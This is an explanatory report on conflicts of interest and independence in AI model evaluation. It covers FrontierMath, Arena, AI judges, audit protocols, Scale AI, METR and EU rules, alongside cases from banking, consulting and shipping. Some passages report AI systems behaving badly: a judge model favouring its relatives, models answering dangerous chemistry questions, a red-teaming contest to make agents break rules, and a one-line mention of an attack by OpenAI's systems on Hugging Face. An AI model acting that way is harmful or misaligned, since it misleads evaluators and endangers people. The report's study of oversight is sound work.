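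In 2012, a unit of JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model for estimating possible losses on a portfolio of credit derivatives, and the bank's separate validation team missed an error in it. The bank's investigation later found that the team had focused on the method and on test results that the unit had supplied. The team had not compared the new model's output with the old one's. A spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year. The model made the trades look safer than they were, though it didn't cause them. The team had little chance of noticing this while it relied on the unit's own tests.

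In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that gives banks more freedom to fit the checks to the risk. The revised guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. A bank can still apply the old principles to a chatbot it buys, but it is no longer expected to do so under US model-risk guidance.

### FrontierMath

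The simplest way to ruin a test is to train a model on its questions or close variants of them. Test makers keep their questions secret for this reason, so it matters who else has a copy.

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, announced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned. In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained online that many of the people who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement.

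Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would hold back. The contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said Epoch had made a mistake in not being more transparent and should have negotiated harder. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation.

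When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%, well below the main figure OpenAI had announced in December. The gap had several possible innocent explanations. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or a better setup, or used an earlier and smaller set of problems. OpenAI's December announcement had also included a lower figure, from a run with less computing, that was close to Epoch's. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use, so Epoch was probably testing a somewhat different model.

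Epoch has since disclosed OpenAI's ownership and access alongside the benchmark. It also withheld from OpenAI some of the problems in a later, harder set, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro did better on those than on the ones OpenAI had. This is decent evidence that OpenAI did not train that model on the solutions.

The secrecy did more damage than the funding. Mathematicians have to be paid to write hard problems, and OpenAI's money produced a test that could also be used on other developers' models. But for a month after the o3 announcement, most readers didn't know that OpenAI owned most of the questions on which it had reported a record score. The verbal agreement, as Epoch described it, covered only training, but a developer can also use a test to choose between versions of a model, which makes the winning version's score a little too high.

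### When the judge is a relative

Many tests have no single right answer, so developers and evaluators often use an AI model to score the responses. This is cheap and fast, but the scoring model may be related to the model being tested.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named one form of this problem in *Preference Leakage*. Developers often train a small model on text that a larger model has written. When the larger model later acts as judge, it tends to favor the small model's answers. The effect was weaker when the judge was a different model from the same family as the one that wrote the text. A developer could cause this bias unintentionally by using the most convenient model for both jobs.

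Scoring models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even if different companies had built them. An auditor that replaces the developer's scoring model with a rival's therefore reduces the correlation between its errors and the developer's, but probably by less than it thinks.

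Human judges may cause the same problem if one company employs them for both training and testing. Some data sellers, including Scale AI, have sold training data to developers while also ranking the developers' models on private tests. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which develops a warning first published in 2024, argues that this is risky even when the seller acts in good faith. The seller has a financial reason to please its customers, but its annotators, the people who write and grade answers, also have tastes that a model trained on their answers will learn. They may then grade the model highly because it writes as they do.

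The researchers simulated this with two imaginary companies. GPT-4o stood in for the annotators at one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for those at the other. They chose these models because the two had almost equal public ratings at the time. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each judged the two trained models on 805 new requests. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 51% of the time, but Claude preferred that model only 39% of the time. Changing the judge moved the model from 7 rating points ahead of its rival to 81 behind.

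The experiment cannot show which judge was more accurate. The model trained on Claude's output may really have been better, and GPT-4o may have been the biased judge. Human annotators also vary more than a single AI model does, so the effect might be smaller at a company with hundreds of them. Still, the result shows that a ranking can depend heavily on whose preferences shaped the training data, even if no test questions leak.

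### Arena

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. Arena uses a statistical model to turn these votes into scores, which estimate each AI model's strength based on which opponents it beat. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them. Developers advertise their rankings and can test unreleased models on the site under code names.

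In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that this private testing distorted the rankings. They analysed about two million votes on 243 models and counted 27 private Meta versions on the main leaderboard in the month before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025, and academic groups had none. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this. The researchers identified the private models by asking each one who had made it, a method that TechCrunch noted is not foolproof.

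A developer that tests 27 versions and publishes only the best score can gain from luck. To measure this, the researchers submitted the same small model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 once and 1,069 the other time, and four models from other companies or teams scored in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is true, but the objection stands because a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from that noise.

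The size of the advantage is less clear. The paper reports its simulation inconsistently, giving the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the researchers had picked the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, which would mean winning 51.6% of the votes against an equal model instead of 50%, and said the gain disappears as new votes come in. Judging by the noise in the duplicate test, picking the best of 27 identical models would add roughly 20 points at first, and less with more votes. Arena's estimate therefore seems closer than 100 points to the true gain from luck alone.

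New votes won't remove the part of the gain that comes from real differences between versions. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, one scored 1,059 and the other 1,097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap could be luck. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, which is true if Arena's voters want what other users want. But a version can also win votes by being chatty and agreeable. Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry was an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version Meta did release ranked much lower.

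#### Votes as training data

Arena also gives developers data to train on. A developer that runs its own model sees every request that Arena's visitors send to it, and testing more versions brings it more requests. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Some requests also recur, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

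To see how useful this data was, the researchers trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. They compared each copy with a rival model on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 questions taken from Arena's users and scored by an AI judge. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data had improved the model's answers to Arena-style questions without improving its general knowledge.

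Arena pointed out that no human had voted in this experiment, so it could not show a gain on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen Arena-Hard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation comes from models trained in the ordinary way and might not hold for one trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment does show that a test set can become a training set despite the changing questions that were supposed to prevent it.

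#### What Arena changed

Arena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as its systems could handle, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It also said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the activity on its leaderboard and that the researchers had left many of them out. The paper's own estimates for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides disagree less on this point than it seems. The remaining dispute is over whether smaller developers knew they could test many versions at once.

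Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each developer to perhaps three versions at a time. Arena did neither. In 2025 it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Its policy as of April 30, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gives any privately tested model a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, and a developer that offers early access to a model on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. But developers can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw any version they don't like. Arena also gives them conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models.

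Meanwhile, Arena has become a large business. In September 2025 the company, then called LMArena, began selling evaluations to developers and other companies. It promised to use the same method for every model regardless of commercial interest. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that these sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June, more than three times the rate in December. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena also released an Alignment Index, which is supposed to measure how far models depart from human values in real use.

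Arena now helps developers improve their models, ranks the results in public, and has begun to judge something close to safety. There is no evidence that paying customers get better scores, and selling better scores would be risky on an open leaderboard with published code. The problems that Singh and colleagues described predate the paid service. They came from choices about access and data that Arena made while it was an academic project and depended on developers to supply models. Selling to developers gives Arena another reason not to reverse those choices. Its chief executive has acknowledged that customers pay for what they use and that the income isn't recurring, so a developer that disliked a new rule could buy less.

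### Grading independence on three scales

Accountants' rules on independence deal mainly with people and money, and would hardly register a shared test or scoring model. Ghanem and Al-Bander published a protocol in September 2026 that tries to fill this gap for audits of AI agents. An auditor gives the audit three separate grades from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do the auditor's tools share with the audited system? | Who could have altered the evidence? |
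|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model version, safeguards and tools | The system itself, which wrote the account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different model version, but some shared tools or hosting | The operator or provider, who keeps the logs |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited organisation pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | The provider, but only before signing and logging the records |
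| 3 | Someone whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produced the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's own auditor gets 0 if it relies on the developer's model for its checks. If the developer won't disclose which components it uses, the second grade can't be higher than 1. A named human must sign the opinion, and the auditor must state what each important record covers, because an authentic log may still be incomplete.

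To illustrate the protocol, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how often different audits would catch faults in an imaginary AI agent that checks invoices. An internal team using a second agent from the same model family, with ordinary logs, would catch and report 5.9% of the faults that left a usable record and none of the rest. An outside firm using the same model family, but with tamper-evident records, would catch 8.9% of the kinds of fault it was worst at finding. An internal team with different tools and secure records would catch 51.6% of the kinds it was worst at finding. That is about six times the outside firm's rate, so on these figures changing the tools helps more than hiring an outsider.

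Nobody has tested the protocol on real audits, and Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that they chose the inputs themselves. Under other plausible assumptions, the 5.9% figure could be between 2% and 15.7%. The only outside user so far is a company that sells verification services, and it graded its own records. It published useful measurements of its own instrument, but none of how well one AI system audits another.

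The value of separate tools depends on whether the people using them are free to report what they find. The comparison between tools and outsiders is especially sensitive to the assumption that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds and a client-paid outside firm 90%. The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that these rates may be far too high, since under the old rules auditors reported only about one in eight of the plants that broke the particulate limit. Some auditors had probably not looked, so this wasn't purely a failure to report. But if an internal team reported only one fault in eight, using different tools would raise its worst-case result to only about 10%. A regulator's auditor using the developer's own model family would do equally well in the same calculation.

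The protocol also leaves test sets out of its list of shared components, which includes models, training data, tools, safeguards and hosting. An auditor could use a different model on different computers, reuse the vendor's 400 requests, and still get a high grade for its tools. Anyone who uses the protocol for AI evaluations should add the test set and the scoring instructions to the list.

### Reasons to share a test

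A common test has advantages, and without one, scores can be almost impossible to compare. SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability, has 500 tasks. Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them, while OpenAI used 477 for several of its models. The companies also gave their models different tools and averaged over different numbers of attempts, and Anthropic changed its method from one release to the next. A reader who compared the headline scores couldn't tell how much of the difference was due to the models.

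A shared test is also much cheaper. Writing 400 good requests takes specialists weeks, and checking the scoring takes longer. If every evaluator had to build its own tests, small nonprofits and public institutes would struggle to take part, and the few firms that could afford it would face less competition. Many users may find more bugs in a common tool than its maker would alone, if they can inspect it.

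An auditor can keep most of these benefits by running the common test and adding a few checks of its own. In the example of the 400 requests, it could write 50 new ones without showing them to the vendor or the developer, and have people read a sample of the answers that the scoring model classified as refusals. Suppose the tested model helps with 1% of the vendor's requests and 12% of the new ones. Then the auditor has either written harder requests or found something that the vendor's test misses, and reading the six failures will probably show which. An embedded assessor that brings its own platform, as Goodfire does at OpenAI, could make the same check by examining some of the raw records without using the platform.

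## What happens when one firm works for both the company and its regulator?

A vendor that works for a developer and also advises its regulator could tilt the advice towards the developer, for example by recommending the kind of test that the developer's model already passes. It could also leak what it learns. If the regulator mentions to the vendor in October which abilities it plans to test in March, the developer could have matching training tasks by December. If the vendor designs the regulator's tests, runs them and interprets the results, within a few years nobody at the regulator may be able to tell whether the vendor did the work properly.

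Biased advice, leaks and dependence on the vendor need to be addressed separately. An information barrier between two of the vendor's teams might stop a leak, but it wouldn't help a regulator that no longer employs anyone who understands the tests.

### McKinsey, the FDA and Purdue

The consulting firm McKinsey worked on 76 contracts for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2008 and 2022 and earned more than $140 million from them. From 2004 to 2019 it also did at least 75 projects for Purdue Pharma, the FDA-regulated maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. *The Firm and the FDA* (2022), an interim report by the Democratic majority's staff on the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, drew on McKinsey's emails and staffing lists and identified at least 22 consultants who had worked for both the FDA and opioid manufacturers, some of them at the same time.

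McKinsey's work for Purdue and the FDA also overlapped in subject. In 2009 a consultant worked on a project in which McKinsey advised Purdue to resist strict treatment under an FDA safety programme for opioids. In 2011 McKinsey assigned the same consultant to the FDA office that oversaw parts of that programme. That year, at least four consultants on a $1.8 million FDA contract about drug safety were also working for Purdue. One of the Purdue projects was to write scripts for a meeting with the FDA about giving OxyContin to children.

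McKinsey used its government work to attract business. In 2014 two partners wrote to Purdue's new chief executive that the firm's strength was "who we know and what we know", and named the FDA as a client.

The best evidence of a leak is from January 2018. A senior FDA official sent a McKinsey partner a document that apparently listed spending proposals on opioids, and asked him to share it with no more than three named colleagues. One of the three, who was working for both the FDA and Purdue, forwarded it to another consultant on the Purdue account, who replied that it was mostly "gibberish". The committee's staff could not establish exactly what the document contained or whether Purdue ever saw it.

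The best evidence of biased advice comes from the same month. McKinsey was drafting a memo for Alex Azar, the incoming head of the department that includes the FDA, and circulated the section on opioids to consultants with opioid clients. Arnab Ghatak, who had led more than 30 projects for Purdue, told his colleagues that he served an opioid manufacturer and suggested extensive changes. One was to have the government pay only for opioids in forms that are harder to abuse. McKinsey had once estimated that forcing ordinary generic versions off the market could bring Purdue and an affiliate $1.1 billion over about three years. A partner who worked for public clients objected to many of Ghatak's changes, and the firm left some out. But several stayed in, and the new draft no longer included a paragraph on the epidemic's toll.

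In its *Statement on report by the US House Committee on Oversight and Reform* (2022), McKinsey described its FDA work as administrative and operational, and denied advising the agency on regulatory decisions or particular drugs. The distinction is partly fair, but one of the FDA projects was to define an office's role in monitoring drug safety, and a firm could help a manufacturer considerably by defining that role narrowly.

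The emails and staffing lists prove that McKinsey used the same people on both sides and that one of them passed on a restricted document, but not that the FDA made a worse decision about any opioid because of McKinsey's advice. The committee's staff were careful to word many of their findings as what "appears" to have happened.

The FDA had relied on McKinsey to report its own conflicts of interest, and one contract covering ten of the firm's projects explicitly required it to do so. The FDA could find no such disclosure and said it learned of McKinsey's opioid clients from the press in early 2021. McKinsey responded that its proposals had often mentioned its experience in the drug industry, but the FDA could not have learned from those mentions that McKinsey consultants were advising Purdue that same week.

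Citeline's *Will US FDA Change Its Conflict Of Interest Policies* reported that, after a hearing in April 2022, the FDA did not expect to give McKinsey new contracts until the investigations ended. In December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to settle federal investigations of its work for Purdue. The settlement also covered an allegation that the firm had hidden its conflicts from the FDA, so no court ruled on the allegation. A former senior partner, Martin Elling, pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by destroying records.

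### PwC Australia

PwC's leak in Australia is better established and did more measurable damage. In December 2013 Peter Collins, a tax partner at the accounting firm, signed a confidentiality agreement with the Australian Treasury so he could advise on laws against tax avoidance by multinational companies. He told colleagues in Australia and abroad what he learned, and PwC used it to find clients who wanted to avoid the main new law, which took effect in January 2016. According to the Australian Senate's *PwC* (2023), the first round of this work earned the firm at least A$2.5 million and put A$180 million of tax at risk every year.

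By April 2016 the tax office had noticed companies working around the law, but the public didn't learn of Collins's part in it until January 2023. PwC had made thousands of claims that its documents were legally privileged, which slowed the tax office. When the tax office found hints of a breach in late 2017, secrecy law prevented it from giving the Treasury the details. In February 2018 Collins signed another confidentiality agreement with the Treasury. The federal police looked at selected documents that year and eventually decided there was too little evidence for a formal investigation.

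In December 2022 the Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates tax agents, cancelled Collins's registration, barred him from reapplying for two years, and found that PwC had lacked adequate arrangements for managing conflicts of interest. It ordered the firm to train its staff and report on its progress twice a year. In March 2023 PwC's chief executive in Australia, Tom Seymour, called the affair a "perception issue". In May, after a Senate committee had published 144 pages of PwC's emails, he stepped down and confirmed that he had received some of Collins's emails.

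PwC then apologised for betraying the government's trust and stood down nine partners. It gave the Australian Senate the names of 63 people who had been emailed the confidential information, but pointed out that it wasn't clear from the emails that anyone was breaking a confidence. At that stage it believed only four of the 63 had been involved in a breach. The Treasury referred the matter to the police again, and a second Senate report examined how PwC had covered up the breach.

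PwC also promised to separate its government work from the rest of the firm, and soon afterwards sold that business for A$1. Such a separation might have helped at McKinsey, but it's not obvious that it would have stopped Collins, a tax partner who attended the Treasury's meetings as a member of an advisory group. A barrier around PwC's government consultants could easily have failed to cover him. Parliament later raised the maximum penalty for promoting tax avoidance schemes about a hundredfold and relaxed the secrecy rules that had prevented the tax office from warning the Treasury.

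### Ships

In shipping, the same firms have worked for both companies and governments for well over a century. These firms, called classification societies, set technical standards for ships and inspect them. The oldest, Lloyd's Register, began in 1760 by grading ships for insurers. Shipowners now choose and pay the society, because a ship without a class certificate is hard to insure. Most flag states, the countries where ships are registered, also authorise the societies to do the safety inspections that international treaties require. On a single visit, a surveyor may check the hull for the owner's class certificate and the lifeboats for the flag state, such as Malta.

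Small flag states have little choice but to rely on classification societies to inspect ships. A ship registered in Malta may need an inspection in Busan, and Malta can't keep engineers in every port. A flag state that has never employed many surveyors is also poorly placed to judge whether a society's surveyors are any good, so it depends on the society almost entirely.

In December 1999 the Maltese-registered tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. The Italian classification society RINA had certified it, even though one of its surveyors had found corrosion weeks before. French courts convicted RINA over the pollution, and the country's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. RINA had argued that it shared Malta's immunity from prosecution because it had acted for Malta. If the courts had agreed, the dual role that compromised RINA would also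 have protected it from prosecution. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off the Spanish coast in 2002, Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping in New York for about $1 billion, but lost because it couldn't show that the society had been reckless.

The arrangement has lasted partly because inspectors from the countries a ship visits also check it. They can board a ship and detain it if it's unsafe, whichever society certified it, and they publish how often each society's ships fail. These checks resemble the repeat measurements that improved the pollution audits in Gujarat. The leading societies have also agreed that a society taking over a ship must obtain the previous society's records and list of overdue repairs, which makes it harder for owners to shop for a lenient society. EU law forbids a society that works for member states from depending on one company for much of its revenue, and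 forbids shipowners and shipbuilders from controlling it. The European Commission assesses these societies at least every two years and can fine them.

Ships have become much safer. The insurer Allianz counted 27 total losses in 2024, compared with more than 200 a year in the early 1990s. Better navigation and newer ships explain some of the improvement, but the record suggests that classification societies can work for both shipowners and regulators without ruining inspections.

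### What US procurement law covers

The US government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, use the term "organisational conflict of interest" for most of what went wrong at McKinsey. A proposed revision in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) defines three types:

- **Impaired objectivity** means that a contractor has interests that could prevent it from giving impartial advice. McKinsey's work for Purdue is an obvious example.
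- **Biased ground rules** means that a contractor has influenced the requirements for another government contract, and could skew the competition in its own favour. A vendor might advise an agency that any AI testing platform needs a feature that only its own platform has.
- **Unequal access to information** means that a bidder has information from the government that its rivals lack.

PwC used the Treasury's confidential information to sell tax advice to companies. The definition of unequal access would have fitted this conduct poorly, because it protects rival bidders. The government's main protection was the confidentiality agreement. None of the three definitions covers an agency's loss of its own expertise.

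Congress ordered the revision in the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act of December 2022. *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*, a guide by the law firm Haynes Boone, attributes the Act to public anger about a consultancy that had advised drug companies and the FDA at the same time. The Act required the new rules to include examples of such conflicts, as well as standard clauses that require contractors to disclose them and that limit the contractors' future contracts.

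The draft rules, published in January 2025, include the example of a regulator whose consultants also work for companies it regulates. They wouldn't forbid this arrangement. A contracting officer could exclude the firm, require a barrier between its teams, or bar it from certain later contracts until a set date. The officer could also accept the risk of biased advice if it was manageable and the benefits of hiring the firm outweighed it. Small purchases and commercial products would be exempt, so an agency buying a ready-made test suite might never have to ask who else the vendor worked for.

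Final rules were due in June 2024. On July 20, 2026, four senators complained that the rules were still unfinished and asked for a timetable (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026). By then the government was rewriting the whole regulation. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) describes packages that included Part 3, where the draft would put the conflict rules, but not Part 9, where they have been until now. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, said two more packages would follow.

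The delay may matter less than the senators feared. The existing rules, which applied to McKinsey, already required agencies to deal with significant conflicts before awarding a contract. Clearer definitions would not have helped an agency that didn't check what its contractor left out.

### Scale AI

Scale AI has sold training data to AI developers, ranked their models in public and helped the US government test them. Meta, one of those developers, owns 49% of it.

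Scale began in 2016 and built its business on labelling data for customers including Google, Meta and OpenAI. In 2024 it started publishing leaderboards that used secret questions to rank the models of some of these customers. To keep the rankings fair, it listed a model only if the developer had not seen the questions before. It also worked with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety to create Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge and reasoning.

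In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, FedScoop reported. The two would develop tests together, and developers could volunteer to have Scale run them. The company said developers could then choose whether to share the results with the government. It also said that without such outside testing, governments would have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be slow and expensive.

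Under this arrangement, the government would help write the tests and its name would give them authority, but it might never see a bad result. It would also have less reason to build the testing team it would need to check Scale's work.

#### Meta buys in

In June 2025 Meta bought its stake in Scale AI for about $15 billion, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). The shares carried no voting rights. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work and took other employees with him. Summer Yue, the research director quoted in Scale's announcement of the government agreement, also moved to Meta.

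Rival developers worried that Meta could learn what they were working on, because a developer's orders for training data reveal a lot about its plans. A developer that suddenly orders 10,000 worked examples of tax returns, for instance, is probably building an AI accountant. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI was winding down its work with Scale, and cited a report that Google planned to leave too. In Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, replied that Meta had been a customer since 2019 and had no preferential access.

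Nobody has shown that Meta received a rival's secrets, but the customers' reaction is still informative because they knew best what Scale could see. Meta's 49% stake carried no votes, which could reassure customers only about the risk of Meta giving Scale orders. It did not change what Scale's former staff already knew, or the remaining staff's interest in keeping such a large owner happy.

#### What became of the government role

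Meta's investment in Scale AI does not seem to have deterred governments from working with the company. Scale AI (2025) announced an agreement with South Korea's AI Safety Institute that October. The American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and later became CAISSI, when "Super Intelligence" was added to its name. It published its first test with Scale in October 2026.

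The test, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions that could have either harmless or dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that experts compiled the questions and Scale tried them on about 30 models. The models got roughly half of them right, and the best got about 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

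This result doesn't flatter the developers who buy Scale's data, which is some evidence against biased advice. But the reported figures are averages, which could hide a bias towards Meta in how its models compared with other companies' models, or in which weaknesses the questions left out. The government chose to test chemistry, and Scale says that interpreting the results and making policy are the government's job. These limits are sensible, but Scale still writes the questions and does the testing, and a chemist at CAISSI who sees only a summary would struggle to notice a badly designed question.

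Procurement law probably wouldn't help here. The partnership is a cooperative research and development agreement, under which an agency and a company do research together and the agency may not pay the company. By law this isn't a procurement contract, so the rules on organisational conflicts don't apply, even though all three kinds of conflict could arise. Scale might evaluate its customers or Meta too leniently. It knows which questions the government considers dangerous, and could sell developers training data on the same topics. It could also help define tests that the government later pays somebody to run. There is no evidence that it has done any of these things.

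Scale AI wants a larger role. Its *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) calls outside evaluators the "backbone" of a proposed national system, in which they would write the tests, run them and report to the government. It complains that developers currently control what gets tested and disclosed. The criticism is good, but it also applies to Scale's own 2025 arrangement, which let developers keep their results from the government.

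Scale's original business, supplying data to AI developers, has become less important. In July 2026 it hired Francis deSouza, formerly of Google Cloud, as chief executive. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, interpreted this as a turn towards selling AI to ordinary businesses. In December Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that supplies developers, though it said it was still investing in that business. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, lists OpenAI and Google among the team's clients, so one or both may have stayed or come back. As Scale moves towards corporate and government customers, it will depend less on any one developer's orders, but Meta still owns its stake.

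### Other evaluators with government clients

METR also works with the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. In 2023, when it was called ARC Evals and had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, it became a partner of the British government taskforce that later grew into the institute. METR refuses developers' money, which removes one source of biased advice. But an employee who has seen unpublished results at Anthropic may still find it hard to advise a regulator without drawing on them.

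Gray Swan, an American company, sells software that protects AI systems from attack. In 2025 it and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules. Anthropic has since reported results on a test derived from the competition. The competition gave the government a large supply of real attacks and gave Gray Swan a detailed record of the weaknesses its products are meant to fix.

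Faculty, a British company, has done safety work for the institute and has also resold OpenAI's models to businesses. In January 2026 Accenture, which is both Anthropic's business partner and one of its evaluators, announced that it would buy Faculty. A government that had checked Faculty's ties when signing a contract would then have needed to check them again.

The UK has protected itself against dependence on contractors better than most governments. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute has built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world since November 2023. Because its staff run their own tests, the institute can repeat part of a contractor's work and notice odd results. The American centre also tests some models itself. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)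 reported agreements in May 2026 that let the centre evaluate developers' models before and after release.

### Who may evaluate for the European Commission

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose AI models on its behalf. In March 2026 it published draft rules on who would count as independent. The draft rules cover ties between an expert and a developer through ownership, governance, management, staff, resources or contracts during the previous 12 months.

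In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) argued that the draft's conflict-of-interest rules were weaker than those at comparable EU agencies. The Commission would only have to take experts' conflicts into account, and experts would not have to declare them. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for a drug company within the past three years, and its rules also cover unpaid advice. The European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare their interests from the past five years, including investments and research funding. Both agencies publish the declarations.

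Uuk also pointed out that a rule based on contracts misses research grants, seats on advisory boards and access to computing. Such a rule could therefore miss METR's free tokens. The draft rules' 12-month limit also means that an engineer who left OpenAI 13 months ago could evaluate its newest model without their time there counting against them, although some of their former colleagues probably built it.

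Uuk proposed looser rules until August 2028. Experts could come straight from a developer if they had cut all current ties, because so few other people were qualified. After that, a conflict with any developer in the previous 12 months would disqualify an expert, and the Commission would consider older ties, up to three years back, only if they were with the developer under evaluation. Experts would also have to wait 12 months after an evaluation before joining a developer. This waiting period is the most important part of the proposal because a possible future employer can offer an expert a job, while a former employer has little influence left apart from any shares the expert kept.

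### The American search for trusted evaluators

In the autumn of 2026, American officials and developers were looking for evaluators that both could trust. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the White House wanted the industry to police itself, so the main question was who would do it. Some officials and executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the largest developers.

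METR attracted much of the criticism. It had investigated the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An Anthropic employee had also moved to METR. Critics also objected to METR's ties to effective altruism, a movement long worried about dangerous AI. METR replied that it took no funding from the leading developers and that Christiano had joined the board only after the investigation ended.

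Christiano could not have used a seat he didn't yet hold, though an outsider can't know when anyone first discussed the appointment. The complaint about effective altruism concerns what METR's staff believe. They might exaggerate a risk if they expect AI to be dangerous, but an evaluator that expects AI to be harmless might overlook one. Excluding everyone with a prior opinion isn't practical, because it would leave nobody who had thought about the subject.

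The alternatives also had problems. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would give each reviewer a reason to be harsh and a chance to learn its rival's secrets. A former adviser to President Trump proposed John Carmack, a well-known programmer. The contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for its clients, but it has large government contracts to protect. Its head of AI criticised existing tests for measuring performance and neglecting things like how often a model writes insecure code.

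### Why a regulator might accept the conflict

Developers and safety officials told Curi that the field had always been small and that people from the leading developers were well suited to evaluate models. Developers have an interest in saying this, but it's largely true. The Australian Treasury consulted Collins because he knew how multinational companies arranged their taxes, which he had learned as their paid adviser. An adviser without such clients might have missed the loopholes that PwC later sold.

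A regulator can learn less from an ignorant evaluator than from a biased one. Suppose, for illustration, that a vendor with ties to a developer would find 80% of the faults in its model, while an unconnected newcomer would find and report 30%. The regulator would learn of fewer faults from the vendor only if the vendor hid more than five-eighths of what it found. This comparison assumes that the hidden faults are no worse than the rest, but a vendor that wanted to protect a customer would hide the serious ones first.

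The argument is also much stronger for biased advice than for leaks. If a regulator knows that its adviser works for a developer, it can discount the adviser's recommendations and ask somebody else. But it can't take back a secret test once the developer has it, and it may keep sharing secrets for years before it discovers the leak, as the Australian Treasury did.

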